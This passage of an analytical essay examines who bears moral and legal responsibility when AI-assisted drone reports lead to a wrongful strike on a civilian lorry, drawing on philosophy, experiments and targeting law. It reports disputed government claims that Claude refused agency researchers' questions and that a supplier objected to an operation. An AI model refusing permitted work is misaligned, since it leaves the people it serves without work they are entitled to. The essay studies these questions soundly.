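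Views differ on reports that play no part in the strike. Suppose the second drone's supervisor sends the location after the officer has approved the strike. For Gardner, help that has no effect on the main wrongdoer is a failed attempt to help, which may be wrong but isn't complicity.

Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, takes the opposite view. He discusses a New Zealander named Larkin, who overheard a plan to rob a liquor store and went to stand watch outside without telling the robbers. A court found that Larkin had arrived too late to be an accomplice to the burglary. Kutz argues that if he had arrived in time, keeping watch would have made him one, even if it had no effect on the burglary. Kutz bases complicity on whether the helper meant to help and did something that could have helped. By this standard, a supervisor who sent the second report to bring about a wrongful strike would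 be complicit in it.

Lepora and Goodin's view of the late report is less clear. Their third factor includes the contribution that an act "might make", which could cover the report. But *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their categories, does not count people with no causal connection to the harm as complicit, however suspect their behaviour. Before relying on any of these views, an investigator should check who saw the second report. If it reached the officer before the approval, the officer may have taken it as confirmation, in which case it was not redundant.

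Kutz's other main case is that of Tally, a judge in Alabama in the 1890s, who learned that his brothers-in-law were hunting a man named Ross and that someone had telegraphed Ross a warning. Tally telegraphed the operator not to deliver it, and the brothers-in-law killed Ross. The court held that Tally was guilty if he had deprived Ross of "a single chance of life", even if Ross would probably not have used it. Kutz doesn't think Tally caused the death by doing this, but he agrees that Tally was an accomplice.

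A designer who leaves the picture out of the drone's message also removes a chance of rescue. That a hurried officer would probably have ignored the picture is not a complete defence. But Tally wanted Ross to die, while the designer may only have wanted a shorter message. On Kutz's account, the designer is therefore not complicit in the way Tally was, although leaving out the picture may still have been careless.

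### When the sender did not know about the strike

Suppose a company's unarmed drone surveys irrigation channels and marks every vehicle on a shared map so that the company's crews can avoid traffic. The army connects the map to an artillery battery without telling the company, and the battery fires on a lorry marked on the map.

The company had no part in any hunt for launchers, so Kutz's principle does not apply to it. In Lepora and Goodin's scheme, a contributor who did not know about the harm or their own role in it is complicit but not blameworthy. Gardner would accept that the map contributed causally, but he leaves open the further questions that intention and knowledge raise. None of the three accounts gives a reason to blame the company for the first strike.

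The company is more to blame if it should have known that its customer would use the locations for a strike. In Kutz's robbery example, a gun dealer fails to check a customer's police record and sells the robbers their shotgun. The dealer never joined the robbery but is still at fault for not checking. The survey company would be similarly at fault if its customer suddenly asked for every vehicle's position to within a metre, updated each second, which is more detail than anyone needs to avoid traffic. Once the company learns of the first strike, it can't claim that it had no reason to expect the second.

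Military senders can rarely claim they had no idea a strike might follow. More often they knew about the strike but not that the target was wrong, which is different from knowingly contributing to a wrongful strike. In 2011, Americans told Turkey about a group crossing its border, and Turkish aircraft then killed 34 civilians. The Americans may have expected an attack, but their responsibility depends heavily on how weak they knew the evidence to be.

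Neither the drone supervisor nor the commander knew that this particular lorry was civilian. But a commander who has read test results showing that most reports are false knows that wrongful strikes will follow unless someone catches the errors. Not knowing which vehicle will be hit therefore does little to excuse leaving the officers without pictures.

### Whether people who send locations become liable to attack

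Philosophers also ask whether contributing to a threat makes someone *liable* to defensive force, meaning that attacking them to stop the threat would not violate their rights. Liability in this sense concerns preventing harm, not punishment, and is separate from the law, which protects civilians unless they take a direct part in hostilities.

McMahan holds that the same moral principles govern killing in war and in self-defence outside war. People become liable through their own responsibility for an unjust threat, not by wearing a uniform. He gives the example of a man who tampers with a car's brakes, hoping to kill the driver. The next day, the driver can avoid going over a cliff only by steering into that man, and is permitted to do so. A person can therefore be liable for a threat they set up earlier and have since walked away from.

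This view threatens to make many civilians liable, because they pay for wars, supply them and vote for them. *Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War* (Fabre 2009) examines how such participation affects the protection of civilians. Beebee and Kaiserman report that, for Fabre, taking part in a wrongful war is not enough for liability, because each person's own contribution must also reach a threshold of causal significance. McMahan similarly thinks that when an army medic treats a soldier, the medic's contribution to the threat the soldier poses is too remote to be an act of war. Helen Frowe, by contrast, thinks many civilians on an unjust side do become liable, but are protected because it is difficult to identify them, or to attack them without killing innocent people.

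According to Justice Everywhere's *Introduction*, some writers judge liability by what a person supplies. Supplying weapons can make someone liable, while supplying food and medicine does not. A location can belong in either category because the same coordinates could direct an ambulance or a shell. The sender's purpose therefore matters more than the content of the message.

A civilian who phones in the position of a house for an unjust attack seems more likely to be liable than someone who makes ammunition, because the caller picks out particular victims and may do so only minutes before the shells land. On McMahan's view, someone who reports the position of a gun that is unjustly shelling a town would not be liable, because the report helps to stop an unjust threat.

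Even a liable person may be attacked only if the attack is necessary to prevent the harm. Killing the caller after the call prevents no harm unless the caller is still correcting the gunners' aim or is about to report another house. The same limit protects most developers, whose work is usually finished long before any particular strike.

Fabre's threshold needs some way to measure a contribution, and Beebee and Kaiserman try to provide one. Suppose two events were enough to cause a harm together, but neither was enough alone. They calculate the first event's contribution by dividing the probability of the harm given that event by the sum of the probabilities of the harm given each event. In their example, a very drunk driver crashes in light rain. If the probability of a crash is 0.9 given the drunkenness and 0.2 given the rain, the drunkenness contributed 0.9 ÷ 1.1, or about 82 percent.

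In the lorry strike, the two events could be the false report and the officer's failure to check it. If these are independent, and a strike happens if and only if both occur, the probability of a strike given the report is the chance that the officer fails to check. Likewise, the probability of a strike given a failure to check is the chance that the software reports the lorry.

| Chance of a false report on such a lorry | Chance that the officer fails to check | Contribution of the report | Contribution of the failure to check |
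|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 98% | 2% |
| 2% | 10% | 83% | 17% |
| 40% | 10% | 20% | 80% |

The first two rows fit the earlier point about routine approval, because the report contributes more when the officer rarely checks. But the last row shows that worse software makes the report's contribution smaller. A developer could fall below a threshold like Fabre's by selling the army a less reliable product, so the measure can't decide liability by itself. Beebee and Kaiserman conclude that a person's degree of contribution depends heavily on circumstances outside their own act, and often won't match the moral lines that writers such as Fabre want to draw. Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn’t Come in Degrees*, rejects the assumption behind all such measures, that one thing can be more of a cause than another.

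Redundant contributions are also a problem if liability requires a causal contribution. Justice Everywhere's *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm* points out that many soldiers would then not be liable, because their side would have posed the same threat without them. Bazargan (2017), in *Noncombatant Immunity and War-Profiteering*, drops the requirement and argues that some people who contribute nothing to an unjust war, notably war profiteers, can still be liable. That would allow the supervisor whose report arrived too late to matter to be held liable, but it would also expose many more civilians to attack.

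## Dividing moral responsibility among the people involved

Adding people to a chain doesn't automatically reduce each person's blame for a death, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided. If the drone supervisor and the approving officer could each easily have saved the two farm workers, both may be fully to blame. An inquiry into the lorry strike has to ask what each person is responsible for, and in what sense, because "responsible" has several meanings.

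### Causing, duty, blame and owing an account

A person can cause a harm, have a duty to prevent it, be to blame for it, or owe others an account of it. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* gives the example of a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the damage but is not to blame, because a child that young can't base decisions on moral principles. A parent who should have been watching may be to blame without having touched the plate.

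In the lorry strike, the battery crew caused the deaths most directly, and the drone supervisor had a duty to watch for errors. The army owes the workers' families an account of what happened and why, even if nobody behaved badly.

In *Bad, Mad, and Cooked*, a chapter on civilian harm by teams of people and AI, Devitt (2022) sets demanding conditions for blame. The person's action must have been faulty and must have caused the harm or contributed significantly to it. An action can be faulty because the person intended the harm, could foresee it and did nothing (recklessness), or never considered a probable harm (negligence). The person must also have understood the situation, been able to intervene and been free to decide. Someone with wrong or missing information is not to blame, unless they kept themselves from learning more.

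### What each person knew and could have changed

**The developer** chose the training images and so knew, or could easily have found out, that few showed loaded farm vehicles. A competent developer would expect the software to do badly on vehicles that were rare in its training images, even though nobody could have foreseen this particular lorry. The developer could have added images, tested the software on farm traffic or warned the army. A clear warning would have moved much of the duty to the commander.

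**The commander** knew that the search area was farmland and could foresee that loaded lorries would drive through it. The commander could have raised the threshold or told the supervisor to look at each vehicle before the software reported it. If half the vehicles in the developer's test were military, the results were misleading, but the commander could have asked what the test area looked like.

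**The drone supervisor** had the video but may not have known that the software had just reported a lorry. An inquiry should find out whether an alert appeared and what was happening on the other drone's video. The supervisor has a good excuse if they were following a real rocket launcher, but not if they ignored an alert to finish a conversation.

**The approving officer** did not know what the lorry was carrying but knew that no picture had arrived. The officer had over four minutes and could have called the supervisor, if a line existed. If it didn't, the only safe choice was to refuse every report that lacked a picture, and an officer who did that might soon have lost the job. This pressure reduces the blame but doesn't remove it, since two lives depended on the decision.

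**The battery commander** had coordinates and an order, and no reason to doubt either. The crew are the least to blame for the deaths, though they may feel the worst about them.

The decision map leaves out two people, the one who gave a single supervisor four drones and the one who designed the officer's screen without video. Before the search began, they had already made a wrong strike likely. They and the commander probably bear the most responsibility, because they had time to think and the problems were easy to fix.

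### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they can predict and control. An engineer who writes a machine's rules can predict what it will do, but a learning machine's behaviour changes with experience in ways its maker or user cannot foresee. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or face a *responsibility gap*, in which someone ought to answer for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for blame.

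Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths. The programmers can say that they warned the army about the weapon's limits and could not predict its choices. It is unfair to blame the commander if the commander could not control which target the weapon chose, and pointless to blame the machine because it can't suffer punishment. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons. He compared them to child soldiers, who act with some independence but can't bear full responsibility for what they do.

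Critics reply that people still control the conditions in which a machine works. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that commanders and developers share responsibility because they set the limits on what an autonomous weapon can do. Devitt cites a similar argument by Miller (2020) that commanders must still prevent their forces from violating the law of war, and so must understand a weapon's purpose, capabilities and limits, and restrict where and when it operates.

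In 2016, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compared autonomous weapons to engineering. Engineers accept that a few structures will fail, and someone decides how much risk is tolerable. People are to blame if they tolerate too much risk or build below the standard, but a failure within a reasonable limit may be nobody's fault.

The lorry strike supports the critics more. A person approved the target, and the drone's error rate was predictable, even though nobody could say which vehicle it would misidentify. The gap argument is stronger when software keeps learning after the army has tested it, or when a gun fires automatically on a drone's report. Even then, somebody chose to use a system whose behaviour they couldn't predict and can answer for that choice.

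A gap in blame can still occur. Suppose the developer had trained the software on thousands of farm lorries, the supervisor and the officer had both studied the video, and the pipes had still looked exactly like launch tubes. Perhaps nobody would be to blame. Sparrow could rightly say that an army can't treat people it has killed as victims of bad luck, but the army can respect them by explaining the deaths, compensating the families and correcting the system, none of which requires anyone to be guilty.

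Longo summarises a useful division of the problem by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, who describe four gaps:

- nobody is fairly to blame for the harm
- the people involved can't explain a decision
- the public gets no explanation from its institutions
- nobody is aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm beforehand

The lorry strike mainly shows the last of these, because the officer who approved it could not see the lorry. The US military said it had "no way of knowing" whether AI had helped select the target in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. That left the public without an explanation, whether or not anyone was to blame.

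### The problem of many hands

Blame was hard to assign in large organisations long before they used machine learning. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands*. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result.

Thompson preferred to judge each official by what they contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it. He objected that holding the person at the top responsible for everything can punish someone who had no real part in the decision, and that holding the whole group responsible treats careful and careless members alike. Ignorance doesn't excuse officials who should have known that mistakes of a certain kind were likely, even if they couldn't have foreseen a particular colleague's mistake. By this standard, the commander can't escape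 blame by saying that nobody could have predicted the irrigation pipes.

Software gives everyone in the chain another excuse. In Longo's account, designers can say they built only an early framework, data scientists that they chose the best metrics, managers that they relied on experts, and operators that the system acted by itself. Devitt draws on Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 listed four barriers to accountability in computing: many hands, bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it. Each excuse may be partly true. An army can weaken these excuses by naming a person for each row of the decision map before the system is used, and by giving that person enough authority to do the job.

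### Blame on the nearest operator

Madeleine Elish, who studies automation, warned in 2019 that blame tends to fall on the human closest to a machine, even when that person had little control over it. She called this person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

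Devitt's main example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across an Arizona road in 2018. The software kept reclassifying her and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator was looking at a phone. A year earlier, Uber had reduced each car's crew from two people to one and made the safety settings less sensitive because the alerts distracted drivers. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Devitt incorrectly writes that a judge found the operator solely liable. The operator should have been watching the road, but Uber should have planned for inattention, because decades of research had shown that people stop paying attention when they monitor a machine that rarely fails.

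Officials often blame civilian deaths on "bad apples", who kill deliberately, or "mad apples", who have lost the ability to make sound decisions. Devitt adds "cooked apples", who are good people put in situations where they can't act well, and thinks armies will increasingly do this to their own people. Such a person may have too little time, depend on information that software has already selected, or feel pressure to agree with the software. After a wrong strike, the public wants someone to answer for it and the operator is easy to find, while the people who designed, bought and maintained the system may never have to explain anything.

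The argument also draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who separates genuine accidents from civilian deaths that result from an army's rules, procedures and training. Officials often describe the second kind as accidents, and an army that believes them has no reason to change its rules. If the lorry strike was an accident, the army can reprimand the officer and carry on, but if it resulted from sending labels without pictures, it will happen again unless the army changes that practice.

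Devitt's example of the 2015 American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, only partly supports the main argument. The military punished 12 of the 16 personnel involved, with measures ranging from formal counselling to removal from command, and Devitt says nobody at higher levels took responsibility for the systems that led to the attack. But the 12 included a general, so punishment was not limited to the nearest operators. Devitt also assumes, rather than proves, that an army can itself bear moral responsibility. Some philosophers disagree because an organisation can't feel guilt. The main argument does not depend on this assumption, because individual people wrote the army's procedures and can answer for them.

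A bad situation does not excuse everything. An approving officer who has four minutes, a working telephone and no other tasks cannot blame the situation. Longo, drawing on the philosopher Maureen Sie, suggests that reviewers distinguish between overload or lack of competence, a culpable breach of the rules, and reasonable disagreement about what the rules should be. An officer who refuses to approve strikes because the threshold seems too low belongs in the last group and should receive a response to the objection rather than punishment.

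Operators can also blame themselves too much. Devitt describes *moral injury*, the psychological harm soldiers suffer when they feel their work has compromised them ethically, and suggests that software could limit how much disturbing material each person sees. Limiting this material could help after a strike but could be dangerous before one, because the picture that distresses the officer may be the only evidence that the target is a farm lorry.

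Devitt proposes interviewing operators about specific decisions to find out when they felt responsible, free to apply their own judgment and able to act. An army could hold these interviews after an exercise. If most approving officers say they never felt free to refuse, the army should fix the procedure before using it in combat.

### An experiment on restrictive support

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how people judge their own responsibility when software limits their choices. They recruited 280 people online and kept the results from 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from a delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as bad weather. The screen then showed six possible actions, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

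A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could choose from six, four, two or one of the actions. In the first nine rounds, the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced at least one failure. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

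Participants with one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. The last three groups did not differ significantly from one another. The table shows the share of variation in participants' ranked results that the number of available actions accounts for. Each share is the published test statistic divided by 273, one less than the number of participants.

| Measure | Test statistic (H) | Variation that the number of actions accounts for |
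|---|---|---|
| Own responsibility for the crash | 98.87 | 36% |
| Having caused the crash or been able to prevent it | 58.58 | 21% |
| Having foreseen or understood the crash | 18.56 | 7% |
| The system's responsibility | 11.35 | 4% |
| Correct decisions in the first nine rounds | 128.88 | 47% |

Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups. According to the paper's abstract, neither did ratings of the AI's responsibility, but the results section includes a small difference between the group with one action and the group with six. People who felt less responsible therefore did not clearly shift the blame to anyone else, which resembles a small responsibility gap.

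Participants given only one action also made better decisions, but cutting the options from six to two did not significantly improve accuracy. Designers therefore face a dilemma, because performance improved only when participants had no meaningful choice. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing people's sense of responsibility, as long as a real choice remains. They also warn against offering fake choices just to make someone responsible.

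The experiment unintentionally illustrates that danger. Nobody could have prevented the last crash, yet participants who had several useless actions available felt more responsible for it than those who had only one. An army could likewise add buttons to the approving officer's screen, making the officer feel and look more responsible without protecting anyone on the ground. However, part of the effect may come from earlier rounds, in which participants with more actions made more mistakes. Some may have been thinking of the crashes in those rounds when they answered.

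### How far the result carries over to war

The approving officer's choice most resembles the one-action condition, because the officer can accept or reject the proposed strike. Participants in that condition rejected the only available action in 22 of about 700 decisions, or 3 percent. But rejecting every action did not save the delivery drone, while refusing to fire at a parked lorry saves whoever is in it. The participants also had little experience with drones, and a crash in the simulation hurt nobody.

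*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer military parallel. Cadets played drone operators who decided whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk to others nearby. They reported feeling less responsible when they worked with an AI, whether it was aggressive or cautious, and its advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases. However, an indirect measure of their sense of control rose in those cases, so their reports may not capture everything they felt.

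A machine's advice may influence people about as much as a human's. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then chose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again. Every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their answers only because the researchers asked again.

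*Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a brain-imaging study, found that officer cadets had a weaker sense of control than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even when they did so to help someone. Results from civilians may therefore be a poor guide to how officers experience refusing an order.

Together, these studies make it plausible that an officer with a yes-or-no screen will feel less responsible for a strike. They can't show how large the effect would be in a real war. How responsible the officer feels also doesn't settle who is to blame, because an officer who felt no responsibility may still have ignored an obvious warning.

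### Suppliers that call a product unarmed or non-offensive

Companies that supply sensors, robots and AI models sometimes set limits on military use. A limit on weapons doesn't necessarily cover finding targets for someone else's weapon.

In March 2018 Google told the news site Gizmodo that its technology for Project Maven flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only". The company said it was providing open-source software for recognising objects in unclassified data. Its description left out how the military could use the results. An analyst who reviews a flagged vehicle can pass its position to an aircraft. Thousands of employees objected, and Google left the project that year.

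In June 2018 Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to cause or "directly facilitate" injury to people. This wording could have covered a drone built to send target locations to artillery, though probably not a general surveillance drone that an army later used for this purpose.

Google dropped its list of prohibited AI uses in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, two of its senior executives, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should support national security by working with governments that share their values. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, but it no longer prohibits technologies on the grounds that they help someone injure people.

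In October 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and Unitree, pledged not to weaponize their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They feared that armed robots would endanger people and damage public trust in the industry. They did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence. The pledge clearly covers a robot with a rifle on its back, but it may not cover one that walks ahead of an artillery battery and reports vehicles' locations. If a company knows that the robot's reports will automatically fire a gun, it is helping to build what is effectively a weapon to the people nearby, even though it could argue that the robot itself is unarmed.

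Anthropic wanted its contracts with the Pentagon to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". Amodei wanted them excluded mainly because he thought current AI was not reliable enough to power them. He accepted that they might one day be critical to national defence, and he called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital.

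This limit would cover an AI model that selects a lorry and fires a gun at it with no human involved. It would not cover the strike in the worked example, because an officer approved it. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said that Anthropic was proud to support intelligence analysis and operational planning, and that it left operational decisions to the military.

Accounts differ on how directly Claude was involved in finding targets in the war with Iran. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a *Washington Post* report that Maven, which included Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, also describes the combined system as producing ranked target lists. But Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot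 really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude did not recommend targets directly and mainly helped Maven's other parts work together. Even on that account, Claude helped a system that finds targets for others, and Anthropic's limit allowed this use.

The Pentagon demanded access for "all lawful purposes". Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. The Pentagon and Anthropic appeared to agree about the weapons, but Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) notes that they may have meant different things by "autonomous".

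When Anthropic refused, the department designated it a supply chain risk. The government feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government presented evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to an operation under consideration, saying it would break Claude's terms of use. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Amodei's February statement that the company had never objected to a particular operation.

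A federal court in California ruled for Anthropic in August 2026, finding that the government had retaliated against it for speaking publicly, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But in September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate supply chain risk designation under another law by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Seventeen former national security officials argued that the designation could discourage developers from setting safeguards at all, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

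These rulings don't settle moral responsibility. The government has a good argument that public officials, not a company, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. But a company knows things about its product that the buyer doesn't, and no contract removes its duty to disclose them. A company that gives up control over how the army uses its product is less to blame for a use it couldn't prevent, but just as much to blame for hiding an error rate.

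### Duties and grounds for blame

Longo recommends assigning responsibilities by role before anyone uses a system, in proportion to each person's actual ability and authority. The table lists responsibilities assigned this way for a relay system like the one in the worked example.

| Role | Duty | Grounds for blame | What reduces the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test the software on the traffic it will meet; report its errors | Hiding or never looking for a likely error | A clear warning that the army ignored |
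| Supplier's managers | Find out how the customer will use the product; state honestly what any limit covers | Calling a product non-offensive while knowing that it finds targets | A use that they could not reasonably have discovered |
| Senior officers who design the procedure | Provide enough staff, time and evidence for real checks | Requiring approvals that can't catch errors | Exercises that gave good reason to think the checks worked |
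| Commander | Set the search area and threshold; stop using a system that fails | Continuing after learning that many reports are false | Misleading test results that looked sound on inspection |
| Drone supervisor | Look at reported vehicles; pass on doubts | Ignoring an alert or a visible sign of civilians | Too many drones, or no alert |
| Approving officer | Ask for missing evidence; refuse if it is inadequate | Approving without looking, despite having time and a way to check | No picture, no contact with the supervisor, or punishment for refusing |
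| Battery commander | Check the order, the report's age and the position of friendly troops | Firing despite a clear warning | Coordinates and an order that gave no reason for doubt |
| The army as an institution | Investigate, explain the deaths, compensate the families and correct the system | Concealing the cause or leaving a known fault in place | Nothing removes the duty to explain, even if nobody is to blame |

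## Establishing the legal liability of individuals and states

Someone can deserve blame for the lorry strike without having broken any law, and a state can owe compensation for a death even if nobody committed a crime. Lawyers therefore ask separately whether the enemy may lawfully attack the person who sends a location, whether anyone neglected a duty to check the target, whether anyone committed a crime, and whether a state is legally responsible for the result.

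### Direct participation in hostilities

The law of war protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Soldiers have no such protection, so for relay systems the rule matters mainly when a civilian is involved, such as a contractor who operates the drone or a villager who reports a target's location by phone.

The most detailed guide to the rule is *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, which the ICRC, the International Committee of the Red Cross, published in 2009. It isn't binding. Under the guidance, an act must pass three tests to count as direct participation:

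- **Threshold of harm.** The act is likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects.
- **Direct causation.** The harm follows in one causal step, either from the act itself or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part.
- **Belligerent nexus.** The purpose of the act is to support one side in the conflict and harm the other.

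Sending a target's location for a specific attack passes all three tests. At the meetings that preceded the guidance, experts discussed a civilian woman who repeatedly looked into a building where troops were sheltering, to show the attackers where they were. They thought the decisive point was how important her information was to the attack, and compared it to a "fire control system".

Someone else fired the weapons in that case, so the woman did not cause the harm in one step by herself. The ICRC addresses this by judging the operation as a whole. In its example of a drone attack, the people who fly the aircraft, mark the target, collect data and transmit orders all participate directly, however far they are from the target, even though few of them would cause any harm alone.

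Designing and manufacturing weapons is usually only indirect participation in hostilities, even when an army couldn't fight without them. The experts had doubts about extreme cases, such as nuclear weapons scientists in the Second World War, and disagreed about people who build improvised bombs.

If the drone supervisor in the worked example were a civilian contractor, the enemy could lawfully attack the supervisor during the search. The developer who trained the software months earlier would keep their protection from attack. An engineer who adjusted the alert threshold for that day's search would be a harder case, but the adjustment would probably be an integral part of the operation. The survey company whose traffic map the army secretly connected to a battery resembles the driver in an ICRC example, who remains protected because he doesn't know that his vehicle contains a remote-controlled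 bomb.

The United States uses a looser test. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts the ICRC's requirement of one causal step with the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, which weighs several factors. Both approaches count people who send target locations as direct participants. The manual's examples include artillery spotters and others who relay information to direct an airstrike. The two approaches are more likely to differ on people further removed from the attack, such as the engineer.

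Only people can participate in hostilities, so none of this applies to the drone itself. The drone is an object, and the enemy may attack it if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A relay drone would almost always qualify. A building that houses its servers may also qualify, but the attacker would still have to count any civilian engineers inside when weighing the expected harm to civilians. The ICRC treats the civilian driver of an ammunition lorry far from the front in the same way.

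The ICRC points out that direct participation is not itself a war crime and that the guidance does not settle what happens to participants after capture. But civilians generally lack the immunity from prosecution that soldiers in a war between states have for lawful acts of war. A contractor who sent an accurate location for a lawful strike could therefore face trial under the enemy's domestic law.

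### Who must verify the target

Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, anyone who plans an attack or decides on it must take every feasible step to check that its target is military. Sari notes that the same duty exists in customary law, which also binds states that have not ratified the protocol.

In the lorry strike, the approving officer decided on the attack. The commander who set the search area and threshold arguably helped to plan it. Article 57 also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that this duty extends only to people with the authority and practical possibility to stop the attack. The battery commander had the authority but no information that revealed the mistake. The supervisor could have withdrawn the report, and would therefore have been required to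 do so after seeing the pipes. The developer has no duty under Article 57, although the state's legal review of new weapons may cover the software.

An officer doesn't have to see the target personally, and gunners have always relied on observers. Britain, like many other states, interprets "feasible" as practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military considerations. British commanders must decide using the information reasonably available from all sources. If an officer has four minutes and a telephone, that information would include the drone's video.

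The law also expects an army to make good information available. In 2000, a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating information about targets and direct forces to use the available technical means to identify them. An army would find it hard to meet this standard if it had video of a lorry but sent its officer only a symbol.

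Sari divides verification into four elements, which help to show what went wrong.

| Element | What it requires | What happened in the lorry strike |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Collecting facts about the target | The drone filmed the lorry, but nobody watched |
| Reliability assessment | Judging how far to trust those facts | The officer saw a score of 0.86 without knowing how often such reports were right |
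| Legal characterization | Deciding whether the facts make the target a military objective | The officer relied on the software's label |
| Individuation | Fixing on the particular person or object to attack | The location was correct and the lorry had not moved |

The law sets no minimum percentage for reliability. But if an officer knows that only 32 percent of a drone's reports are correct, as in the earlier calculation, a report alone can't reasonably count as verification. At 96 percent, relying on the report would be easier to defend, especially under fire, but still hard to defend if the lorry was parked, nothing was urgent and one call could have checked the report. Under Article 50 of the protocol, an attacker must also treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

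If the drone's report fires a gun automatically, it is hard to say when the target must be verified. According to Sari, the ICRC suggests that the operator must complete the verification before launching an autonomous weapon. Sari argues that this is impossible when the weapon has yet to find its target, because the duty to verify applies to the actual object under attack and continues until someone or something has identified it. On either view, a commander who switches on the link has not verified a lorry that arrives hours later.

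### Why an honest mistake is rarely a war crime

Failing to verify a target breaches Article 57, but it is not in itself an international crime. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) identifies this as one reason why it is hard to hold individuals responsible when machines are involved. Only the most serious violations of the law of war are war crimes, and liability for them depends on what the accused intended or knew.

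Under the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), it is a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A mistake of fact is a defence if it means that the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. The approving officer believed that the lorry was a rocket launcher and therefore did not intend to attack civilians, even if the belief was careless.

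In May 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because officials had worked out the wrong location for a Yugoslav military supply office. The bombing killed three people. The committee that reviewed the NATO campaign recommended no criminal investigation. It thought that the aircrew bore no responsibility for being given the wrong target, and that senior leaders should not face criminal responsibility when another agency had given them wrong information. The United States nevertheless paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead.

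In September 2009, German colonel Georg Klein ordered an airstrike on two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz, Afghanistan. He relied on infrared video from aircraft, which showed people only as dots, and on an informant who said they were all insurgents. The strike may have killed about 100 people, many of them civilians. German prosecutors closed their investigation in 2010 because Klein had believed no civilians were there.

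Recklessness, or knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is harder to classify. In the 2003 case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The ICC's general rule is stricter and requires that an accused who did not aim to cause a result knew it would follow in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have interpreted this as virtual certainty. Bo and colleagues say the status of recklessness is unsettled and expect unpredictable weapons to revive the dispute.

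A relay system with a known error rate makes this dispute concrete. Suppose a commander knows that only 32 percent of reports identify real military targets and that the officers approve every report. Any one strike has a 68 percent chance of hitting something civilian, which is far from virtual certainty. But if the errors are independent, the chance that ten strikes all hit military targets is 0.32 to the power of 10, or about one in 90,000. The commander is therefore virtually certain that at least one of the ten will hit something civilian.

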